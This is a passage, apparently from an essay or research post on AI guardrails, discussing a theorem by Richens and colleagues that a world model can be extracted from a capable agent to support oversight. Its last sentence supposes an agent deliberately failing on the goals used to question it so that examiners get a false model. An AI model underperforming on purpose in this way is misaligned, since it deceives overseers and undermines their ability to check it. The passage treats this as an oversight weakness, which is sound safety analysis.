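A guardrail also has to understand the agent's environment about as well as the agent does. Richens and colleagues note that agents are commonly expected to become capable faster than people can build accurate models of their environments. Their theorem offers a possible remedy, which is to extract a model from the agent itself. That model would improve as the agent got better at long tasks. But someone would first have to build the agent, and the guarantee holds only if the agent does well on the goals used to question it. An agent that deliberately failed at some of those goals could leave its examiners with a false model.
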